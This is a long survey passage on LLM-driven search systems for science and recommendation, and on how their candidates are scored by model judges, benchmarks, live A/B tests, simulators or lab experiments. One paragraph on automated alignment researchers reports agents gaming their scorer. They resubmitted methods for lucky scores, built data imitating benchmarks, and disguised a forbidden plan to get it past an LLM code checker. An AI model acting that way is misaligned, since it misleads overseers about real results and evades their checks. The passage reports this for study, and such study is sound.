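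The formula turns the judge's preferences into a scale that measures only those preferences. If the judge preferred the longer of two equally good hypotheses 64% of the time, long hypotheses would end up rated about 100 points above short ones. Gottweis and colleagues found a similar bias related to the order in which hypotheses were presented, and the debate format reduced it. They also gave the agent that criticizes hypotheses a search tool, because without one the system could produce ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

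Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as Co-Scientist ran. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system does not directly optimize the rating, which rises because the tournament's results feed back to the other agents. But the feedback shows the agents which hypotheses win, so the ratings would also rise if the agents were only getting better at persuading the judge. On 15 biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than other LLMs' hypotheses and the experts' best guesses, but Co-Scientist's own tournament produced all of these ratings, so the same caution applies.

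In a smaller test, human experts rated the output for 11 research goals without knowing which system had written each hypothesis. They gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact. This is better evidence than the model-judged ratings, but 11 goals is a small sample, and experts can't tell from reading whether a hypothesis is true.

Laboratory work can, and the paper reports three cases:

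- **Leukemia drugs.** Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, for acute myeloid leukemia. After experts had narrowed down the list, several killed cancer cells selectively in laboratory cultures, at doses that patients could plausibly receive.
- **Liver scarring.** It proposed new drug targets, which reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.
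- **Gene transfer in bacteria.** It suggested how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species. A research group had already found the same answer but not yet published it.

None of these results influenced the tournament. The leukemia and liver experiments tested hypotheses that the system and the experts had already chosen, and the bacterial experiments were finished before Co-Scientist began. The successes suggest that the process as a whole can produce good hypotheses. They are weaker evidence about the judge's rankings, because a fair test of those would also have to include laboratory experiments on some low-ranked hypotheses.

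### Tree search on benchmark scores

In September 2025 Google described a system that doesn't need a model judge, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) in the current version of the paper. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) restrict it to what they call scorable tasks, in which the quality of a program's output can be measured. An LLM rewrites a program, a sandbox runs it on data, and the score helps decide which program to rewrite next.

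ERA picks the program with the highest value of

$$r+\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{V}}{1+v}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs so far, and $r$ is the program's rank among them, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A program's visit count $v$ starts at 1 and rises whenever the search adds a descendant, and $V$ is the sum of all visit counts. With 100 programs and 400 visits, a program that the search has not yet built on gets a bonus of 0.1, equal to about ten places in the ranking, while a leader with 39 visits gets only 0.005. The search would therefore try such a program in tenth place before returning to the leader.

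ERA uses ranks, so the units of the score don't affect its search, unlike in FunSearch. Its formula is close to the one in AlphaProof Nexus, but the first term comes from measured performance instead of an LLM's assessment of unfinished proofs. Almost the same search can therefore run on either kind of scorer.

In one of ERA's genomics tasks, programs must correct data on gene activity in individual cells for differences in how laboratories handled their samples, without erasing real biological differences. Thirteen metrics measure how well they do both. ERA searched on one dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then tested the winning programs on six others with 1.7 million cells. The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. Part of its advantage came from applying one existing method to the data before running another.

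The other task was to forecast hospital admissions for COVID-19 in US states and territories. Forecasters submit ranges as well as single numbers, and a score called the weighted interval score penalizes both wide ranges and misses. For a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is

$$\text{width}+10\times\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside}.$$

If 150 patients arrive, a forecast of 100 to 140 has a penalty of $40+10\times10=140$, while a wider forecast of 90 to 160 has a penalty of 70. The full score combines the penalties for several such ranges with the error of the middle forecast. ERA's average score over the 2024–2025 season was 26, about 10% lower than the 29 scored by the official combination of many teams' forecasts.

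That comparison is retrospective. For each period, ERA chose a model using only the six weeks before it, so the search did not use the outcomes being forecast. But the official forecasters had only each week's first counts, which were often incomplete, whereas ERA used data as they stood on 1 May 2025 and may have benefited from corrections. A prospective test would require ERA to submit its forecasts alongside the other teams, before anyone knew the outcome.

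Aygün and colleagues also tested whether the search itself helped, by comparing 128 steps of ERA with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same LLM. On a flu forecasting task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 72.7 with the search and 92.4 without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only 0.5, within the normal variation between runs. On the genomics task, GPT-5 did slightly better without the search. A measured score seems to help most when the LLM's first attempts leave plenty of room for improvement.

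The genomics experiment includes a small test of Co-Scientist. The team gave ERA ideas from several sources, had it turn each into the best program it could, and counted how many programs beat every method on the public leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Ideas tried | Programs that beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, or no particular idea | 11 | 6 |
| Combinations of two of those methods | 55 | 29 |
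| Gemini Deep Research, a literature-search tool | 9 | 4 |
| Co-Scientist | 12 | 1 |

Co-Scientist's ideas did much worse than the rest, though twelve is a small sample and a new idea is riskier than a combination of two methods that already work. On the COVID task, too, only one of the 14 strategies that beat the official forecast came from Co-Scientist, and ten were combinations. An LLM can evidently rate ideas highly that don't lead to better programs.

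### How well models judge research ideas

Several recent benchmarks test this kind of judgment directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether LLMs prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. An LLM wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and whose raters were confident.

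The team estimates that a different researcher would agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best LLM, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points, and even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that guessed would match 55 or more of the 92 preferences (60%) about 4% of the time, so if ten models were all guessing, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be about one in three.

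Skill at other tasks does not seem to carry over to this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both perform near chance on TASTE.

In TASTE, Fable 5 seemed to do worse when both proposals answered the same question. For a search, this is more worrying than the average, because rival candidates in a tournament like Co-Scientist's nearly always answer the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the matter, but it would be worth testing more pairs of this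 kind next.

The human preferences aren't a perfect standard either, since researchers' agreement before the discussions was only 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web, so neither had the resources to form a considered opinion. Co-Scientist's judge works under better conditions, with a debate before each decision and criticism from an agent that can search the literature. TASTE tests quick judgment of safety research, so it may underrate an elaborate judge in biology.

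Benchmarks that use later events instead of opinions avoid part of this problem. *TastyBench* asked LLMs to predict which papers would gain citations faster, and the models did badly. Its developers suspect that citation speed is a flawed proxy for quality, and a popular topic can attract citations to a mediocre paper. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six LLMs write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches.

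In a blind review for IdeaTaste, experts rated the LLMs' proposals below the real papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. This is a problem for a judge that reads only text, because presentation is the easiest quality to see in text, but the judge's scores are useful to the search only if they predict success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

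### Automated researchers with measurable goals

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let agents test ideas in the field that TASTE covers and learn from the results. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior in LLMs that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each agent wrote a training program, ran it for up to about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw the score before trying again.

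The score starts from three to five benchmarks for the behavior in question. For each benchmark, the scorer computes how much of the distance to a perfect result the new training has covered:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark covers half the distance to 1.0. The fitness score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that covers 50%, 50% and 4% on three benchmarks gets 22%. It loses to one that covers 30% on all three, even though its ordinary average is higher, at 35%.

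Two checks protect the score. Before training, an LLM reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers. After training, a second check rejects any method that clearly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, however well it scored. The remaining methods appear on a shared leaderboard with their code. The agents decide for themselves what to build on, as did the agents that wrote Google's quantum programs.

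The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, and the top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The team chose the leading method with the best result on that benchmark for final checks on larger models and with Petri, a tool that puts a model through long adversarial conversations and grades its conduct. The improvement carried over to the larger models, and the Petri grades were also better in almost every case.

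Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviors that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The result still suggests that making and scoring many attempts can compensate for weak judgment about ideas. In further runs, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

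Agents in this kind of search still try to exploit the scorer, and the team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, deliberately using the kind of chance selection that inflated the results for Gemini's probes. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the LLM that reads the code. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

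Some benchmarks score answers with a fixed rule, while others have an LLM grade free-form answers. These LLM graders have a much narrower task than the LLM judge in Co-Scientist's tournament. Deciding whether a reply gives in to a user's false belief is easier than deciding which of two research ideas will succeed, and people can check a sample of the grades.

Chen and colleagues also tried using an LLM to judge ideas, allowing two agents to submit only methods it rated as sufficiently novel. These agents' scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs, but when tested with Petri, the novel method did much better on one behavior and worse on the other. The novelty requirement widened the search but did not reliably make the results more general.

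A separate experiment used Petri as the fitness score. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri scored more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search optimized the Petri score, the 65% is weaker evidence of good behavior than Petri's results on the small models, which weren't used to select anything.

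### Softer scorers and harder ones

The systems in this family did not move in one direction between 2024 and 2026. The table lists them by date.

| System | What it selected among | What made the selection | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, August 2024 | Ideas | A filter for similarity to published work | Automated review |
| Co-Scientist, February 2025 | Hypotheses in prose | An LLM tournament | Expert ratings and laboratory tests |
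| The AI Scientist-v2, April 2025 | Experiment code | An LLM's reading of the results | Review at a workshop |
| ERA, September 2025 | Programs | Benchmark scores on stored data | Other datasets, forecasts for a past season |
| Agents of Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | Training methods | Benchmark scores, some graded by an LLM | A hidden benchmark, Petri, larger models |

The AI Scientist is the closest example of a system changing its scorer while its task stayed the same. Its first version ran experiments in a fixed order. Its second used the results to decide which experiments to continue, so it relied more on measurement, although an LLM still interpreted the results. Co-Scientist instead used an LLM's preferences as its main score. These preferences did not replace a measurement, because earlier systems like FunSearch could not score a hypothesis written in prose.

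The choice of scorer seems to depend more on the type of candidate than on the date. Developers measure a candidate's performance if it is a program and suitable data exist, but they use a model to judge ideas because the real test might take months in a laboratory. ERA uses LLMs to supply ideas and a benchmark to select which ones to keep. This works only where a good benchmark already exists, and ERA's developers, Aygün and colleagues, distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about theories and causes.

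## Live services and laboratory experiments as scorers

Google's cloud customers and the developers of GPU kernels measured live results after a search had ended, if at all. Only a few published systems let live or laboratory results decide which model-written candidates survive. The clearest cases come from companies that recommend videos, which can run A/B tests. An A/B test randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of a service and compares how the two groups behave.

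### YouTube's two loops

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini models rewrite parts of the model that ranks videos on YouTube. They can change its network structure, its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) or its reward (the formula that defines a good recommendation). Two agents divide the work and share a journal of every configuration and its results.

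The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, train models on recent user data and score them. For a new optimizer or structure, the score is the model's error on stored data. This doesn't work for a new reward, because changing the reward also changes what the error measures. Predicting clicks alone is easier than predicting clicks and satisfaction, so a model that predicts only clicks would have a lower error even if its recommendations were worse. The agent instead scores rewards with a proxy, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time.

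The online agent runs once a day:

1. An LLM ranks the configurations in the journal by how well it expects them to do with real users, within set limits on harm to other metrics.
2. The system trains the highest-ranked ones and gives each a share of YouTube's traffic.
3. It writes the live metrics into the journal.
4. At the next ranking, it ends the tests of configurations that have dropped out of the top group.

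Live metrics therefore affect which tests continue and what the offline agent proposes next. They do so through an LLM that reads the journal, whereas FunSearch used a formula to convert scores into probabilities of being chosen as a parent. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the live metrics at the end, so they presumably still decide whether to launch.

The table shows five of the changes to YouTube's watch page, with 95% confidence intervals. The company does not name the two metrics.

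| Change | Effect on YouTube as a whole | Effect on the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

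These gains are tiny, but so are most gains on a mature service. On average, the system's improvements beat 64% of launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the watch-page metric. The refined structure improved only the watch-page metric, perhaps because people spent time there that they would otherwise have spent elsewhere on YouTube.

The last row is the purest example of a live metric used as a fitness score, because the system had no offline score for these settings and relied entirely on tests with users. It found values for four settings in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics at once. However, each candidate was only a set of four numbers, and an ordinary tuning program could also have searched for these. The offline loop produced the more inventive changes, such as the new network structure, before any user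 saw them.

### Live tests at Kuaishou

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that uses live results more directly. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, its LLM agents spent three weeks proposing changes to two recommendation services, writing the code and running the A/B tests. Of 374 ideas, 106 passed a review that included people, 100 reached users, and ten did well enough to launch.

The cut from 100 to ten was based on live data. Each A/B test supplies the fitness score and also limits which changes can be kept. After each test, an agent decides whether to keep the change, discard it or extend the test. It can keep a change only if the main metric improves by a minimum amount, the improvement is statistically significant, and other parts of the business suffer no unacceptable harm. A change that causes severe harm is blocked, while one that causes moderate harm goes to people, who can approve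 it if the gain is large enough.

One change took two rounds. The aim was to increase watch time, and the first version multiplied each video's ranking score by $1+\beta P$, where $P$ reflects how much people share, save or replay the video. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which could have been chance, and use among people aged 18 to 30 fell slightly. The agents concluded that the formula was probably promoting bait along with good videos. The second version ranked videos by

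$$B\,\bigl(1+\beta(u)\max(P-\tau,\,0)\bigr),$$

where $B$ is a base score aimed at watch time, $\beta(u)$ depends on how active the user is, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\tau$ is 0.3, a video with $P=0.2$ gets no boost, and one with $P=0.8$ gets a boost based on 0.5. Watch time rose by 0.071%.

This resembles a step in an evolutionary search, since the second version built on the first and on its measured result, but AgentX does not use a formula to select parents from a population. It stores the reasons for failures and retrieves them when it plans new experiments. It also revises its own agents' instructions, but it chooses which revisions to keep using an LLM's grades on replayed tasks.

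With the usual 5% threshold for significance, 100 useless changes would produce about 2.5 apparent improvements by chance, and the other requirements would remove some of those. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the ten successes, but it may still have inflated their measured effects, as it did for the best of the Gemini probes. The eight successes in the main feed add up to a 0.561% increase in time spent in the app, or about 0.07% each. Comparison with a group of users who received none of the eight changes would give a better estimate of the total.

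Engineers' ideas reached launch nearly twice as often as AgentX's (5.1% compared with 2.7%), but each AgentX worker ran about 12 experiments at once, while an engineer ran 1.5. Kuaishou estimates that an AgentX worker produced 3.7 times as much extra app time per week as an engineer.

In a separate study, the same team first screened candidates offline. AgentX combined parts of published recommendation models into 214 new ones, and 104 of them beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public datasets. The team tested 22 models on users. Five improved the live metrics, and two were good enough to launch. The screening kept most weak candidates away from users, but offline scores still predicted live performance poorly.

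A change to a model can also raise an offline score for a reason its designer did not intend. In one experiment, AgentX added a component called a gate to a model, and a measure of ranking accuracy rose by 0.0003. The training logs showed that the gate's output had stayed near zero, so AgentX did not count the gain. A one-line repair made the gate work, and the gain rose to 0.0022.

### Offline searches at Meta and elsewhere

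Meta has published comparable systems, but they search on stored data. In March, Meta (2026) described its Ranking Engineer Agent, which spends days or weeks training new versions of the models that rank advertisements and uses the results to plan further experiments. Engineers approve its computing budget and make the final decisions. The company reports that the agent doubled average accuracy over the baseline across six models. This probably means it doubled the improvement, because a mature model is unlikely to become twice as accurate.

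*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller numbers for a similar agent at Meta. The agent reduced an experimental model's error on stored data by 0.44% to 2.56%. An engineer can stop or redirect the agent at the end of every stage.

*MLE Agents* (2026) reports that a search-ranking model increased the number of searches by 0.23% in live use. The agent had improved the model against an offline metric, and people controlled the final review and the online experiment, so the live result is a later check. *AutoLR* (2026) mentions NOVA, a system closer to Kuaishou's that promotes a change only after checks that include its effect online. *RecHarness* (2026) points out that even offline, every edit needs a resource-intensive and noisy round of training and validation.

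*Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes GEARS, a Meta system that gets more information from A/B tests that have already run. In one test, the first new version of a service lowered one metric by 0.049% and raised another by 0.282%. The second version raised the first metric by 0.036% and lowered the other by 0.289%. Very active users responded better to the first version and less active users to the second. Because the test had assigned users at random, its data could be used to estimate the effect of giving each group the version that suited it, without exposing any more users to a new version.

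A statistical program generates hundreds of such policies from one test, and an LLM agent chooses among them. Picking the best of hundreds of policies on the same data can favor ones that did well by chance, so GEARS rejects policies that depend on unstable groupings of users. If a policy splits users in two, for example, no more than 15% of them may change groups within six months. Yun and colleagues report gains of 0.011% to 0.37% on nine parts of Meta's services. Live measurements determine which policies survive in GEARS, but the LLM doesn't write the policies.

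### The cost of scoring on users

A common rule for planning A/B tests gives the number of users needed in each group as

$$n\approx\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the metric and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many users, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% threshold. Suppose 5% of visitors buy something and a candidate raises this to 5.05%, a relative gain of 1%. The variance is $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$, so

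$$n\approx\frac{16\times0.0475}{0.0005^2}\approx 3\text{ million}.$$

Testing 1,000 candidates would take about 3 billion exposures, even if all the candidates shared one comparison group. A FunSearch run with two million programs would take about 6 trillion.

Smaller gains take many more users to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. A gain of 0.06%, like the ones at YouTube, would take about 840 million users per group on this metric. Recommendation services track other metrics, such as watch time, and can make them less noisy. When the data allow, AgentX adjusts for each person's behavior before the test. If that behavior has a correlation of 0.7 with behavior during the test, the adjustment roughly halves the number of users needed.

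A service can also put the same person in several tests at once, so 3 billion exposures need not mean 3 billion people. But two tests can't change the same setting for the same person. This was the main obstacle at Kuaishou, where about 173 of the 268 rejected ideas (64.7%) failed because something else, such as another experiment, already controlled the setting they needed. By comparison, 100 ideas reached users.

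Time is another limit. By the third week, AgentX was running 60 experiments at once. At that rate, if each lasted two weeks, testing 1,000 candidates would take about eight months. Users and videos would change over that period, so scores from January and August would not be comparable. Also, if none of the 1,000 candidates had any effect, about 25 would still look significantly better than the existing version by chance.

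Testing on a live service also exposes users to bad candidates. A kernel that gives wrong answers wastes a few seconds on a test machine, but a bad ranking rule gives people worse recommendations until someone stops the test. At Kuaishou, 90 of the 100 changes that reached users were not good enough to launch, even though all had passed review. AgentX limits the damage by allowing changes only to approved settings and releasing them gradually.

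### Autopoiesis

A search can use fresh data from a live service without testing its candidates there. *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the rules for serving LLMs on a group of GPUs as demand changes. The search runs alongside the service, but its scorer is a simulator that replays recorded workloads.

Each candidate consists of two functions. One decides when to change the plan that assigns models and requests to GPUs, and the other computes the new plan. The service regularly sends the search a record of recent requests and available GPUs. The scorer runs each candidate on this record and estimates the total time to finish the work, so a lower score is better. After start-up, each change of plan adds three costs:

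$$t_{\text{stale}}+t_{\text{reconfig}}+t_{\text{serve}}.$$

The total time is the sum of the time spent working under the old plan while the new one is computed, the time spent switching, and the time spent working under the new plan. In one example, a candidate that changed plans twice took $7.6+12.0+25.2=44.8$ seconds. A revised version changed plans five times, but its changes were faster, and it took $5.5+4.0+24.0=33.5$ seconds. The LLM receives this breakdown when it writes the next candidate.

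The scorer runs a candidate's code and measures how long it takes to compute a plan. It estimates the rest from the hardware's specifications. For each operation, it uses either the time the chip needs for the arithmetic or the time it needs to move the data, whichever is longer. If the arithmetic takes 2 milliseconds and moving the data takes 5, the estimate is 5 milliseconds.

A search takes less than ten minutes, and the service then switches to the new rules if they did better in the simulation. The procedure as described has no A/B test before the switch, and the next record does not include how quickly the service worked under the new rules. If the simulator consistently underestimated the overhead of switching plans, for example, the search could keep choosing rules that switch too often.

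The fresh records seem valuable because the best rules depend on the workload. On a stable workload, computing one careful plan took 148 seconds in total, compared with 186 for quick, frequent replanning. On a volatile workload, frequent replanning took 732 seconds and the single plan took 791. Rules evolved for each workload were faster than both, at 124 seconds on the stable one and 651 on the volatile one. Jiang and colleagues report that Autopoiesis was on average 34% better than three existing systems. Those tests used samples of recorded workloads with artificial fluctuations added.

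Google's search for a data-centre scheduling rule used the same kind of scorer. Autopoiesis repeats the search with newer data and deploys the winner automatically, so its workloads are the part that comes from a live service.

### Experiments in the laboratory

A laboratory can sometimes test far more candidates than a live service, because small reactions can run side by side without affecting one another. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed the ingredients and measured the protein produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

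The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds. The best recipe cut the cost of making a standard test protein by 40% compared with the previous best. Physical measurements guided the search, unlike in Google's Co-Scientist, whose laboratory tests came after its tournament of hypotheses.

The method is only loosely evolutionary. Later recipes build on earlier results, but the model interprets the data and designs each batch itself, with no separate rule for selecting parents. The candidates are also recipes, not programs. Because the work used one protein, the recipe may save less on other proteins.

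This approach suits measurements that are small, fast and easy to repeat. With slower measurements, such as battery tests, the search system has to be more selective about which candidates it tests.

### Janus and proxies that learn

Janus, the system by Liu and colleagues that uses proxies to choose candidates for real evaluation, is designed for this situation. To avoid the kind of drift that misled the fluorescent-protein search, it evolves the proxies along with the candidates:

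1. An LLM writes several proxy programs from a description of the problem, using what it knows about the physics or engineering involved.
2. Janus adjusts the numbers in each proxy to fit the real results collected so far, and favors proxies that rank the best candidates correctly.
3. The proxies score new candidates. Janus sends some of them for real evaluation, giving weight to predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty.
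4. The real results change how much Janus relies on each proxy, and the LLM uses them to write better ones.

Janus also sends some candidates for real evaluation without consulting the proxies, in case all of them share the same blind spot.

Because a proxy may work well for one type of candidate and badly for another, Janus keeps a separate rating for each type:

$$F=(1-\alpha)F_{\text{past}}+\alpha g,\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}.$$

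$F_{\text{past}}$ is how well the proxy ranks the stored results, $n$ is the number of its recommendations that have since had a real evaluation, and $g$ is how well those turned out. The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly new evidence changes the proxy's rating. Suppose $\kappa$ is 5 and $F_{\text{past}}$ is 0.9. If five recommendations are evaluated and $g$ is 0.1, the rating falls to 0.5.

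The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the final improvement achieved by a search without proxies.

| Task | With Janus | Without proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 32 | 82 |
| Network congestion | 100 | 222 |
| Optical wavelength splitter | 40 | 48 |
| Chemical reactor | 3 | 15 |
| Deliveries of perishable goods | 5 | 29 |

The reported saving of 59.1% is the average of the five percentages. Across all evaluations, the saving is about 55%, or 180 evaluations instead of 396. The quality of the LLM also matters. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus improved more slowly on the battery task than the search without proxies did, although it finished ahead.

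All five "real" evaluations are simulations. In the battery task, the scorer simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then uses another predictor to estimate battery life, so even the score used to correct the proxies relies on a proxy. If physical cells were tested one at a time for four days each, cutting the evaluations from 82 to 32 would save 200 days, but only if the proxies worked as well on real batteries.

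At least two of the simulated tasks use fixed random scenarios so that luck doesn't favor one candidate over another, but an A/B test on a live service can make a good candidate look bad by chance. Janus could then downgrade a proxy that had been right. If effects were as small as those at YouTube and Kuaishou, Janus would probably have to give uncertain results less weight when it updates the ratings.
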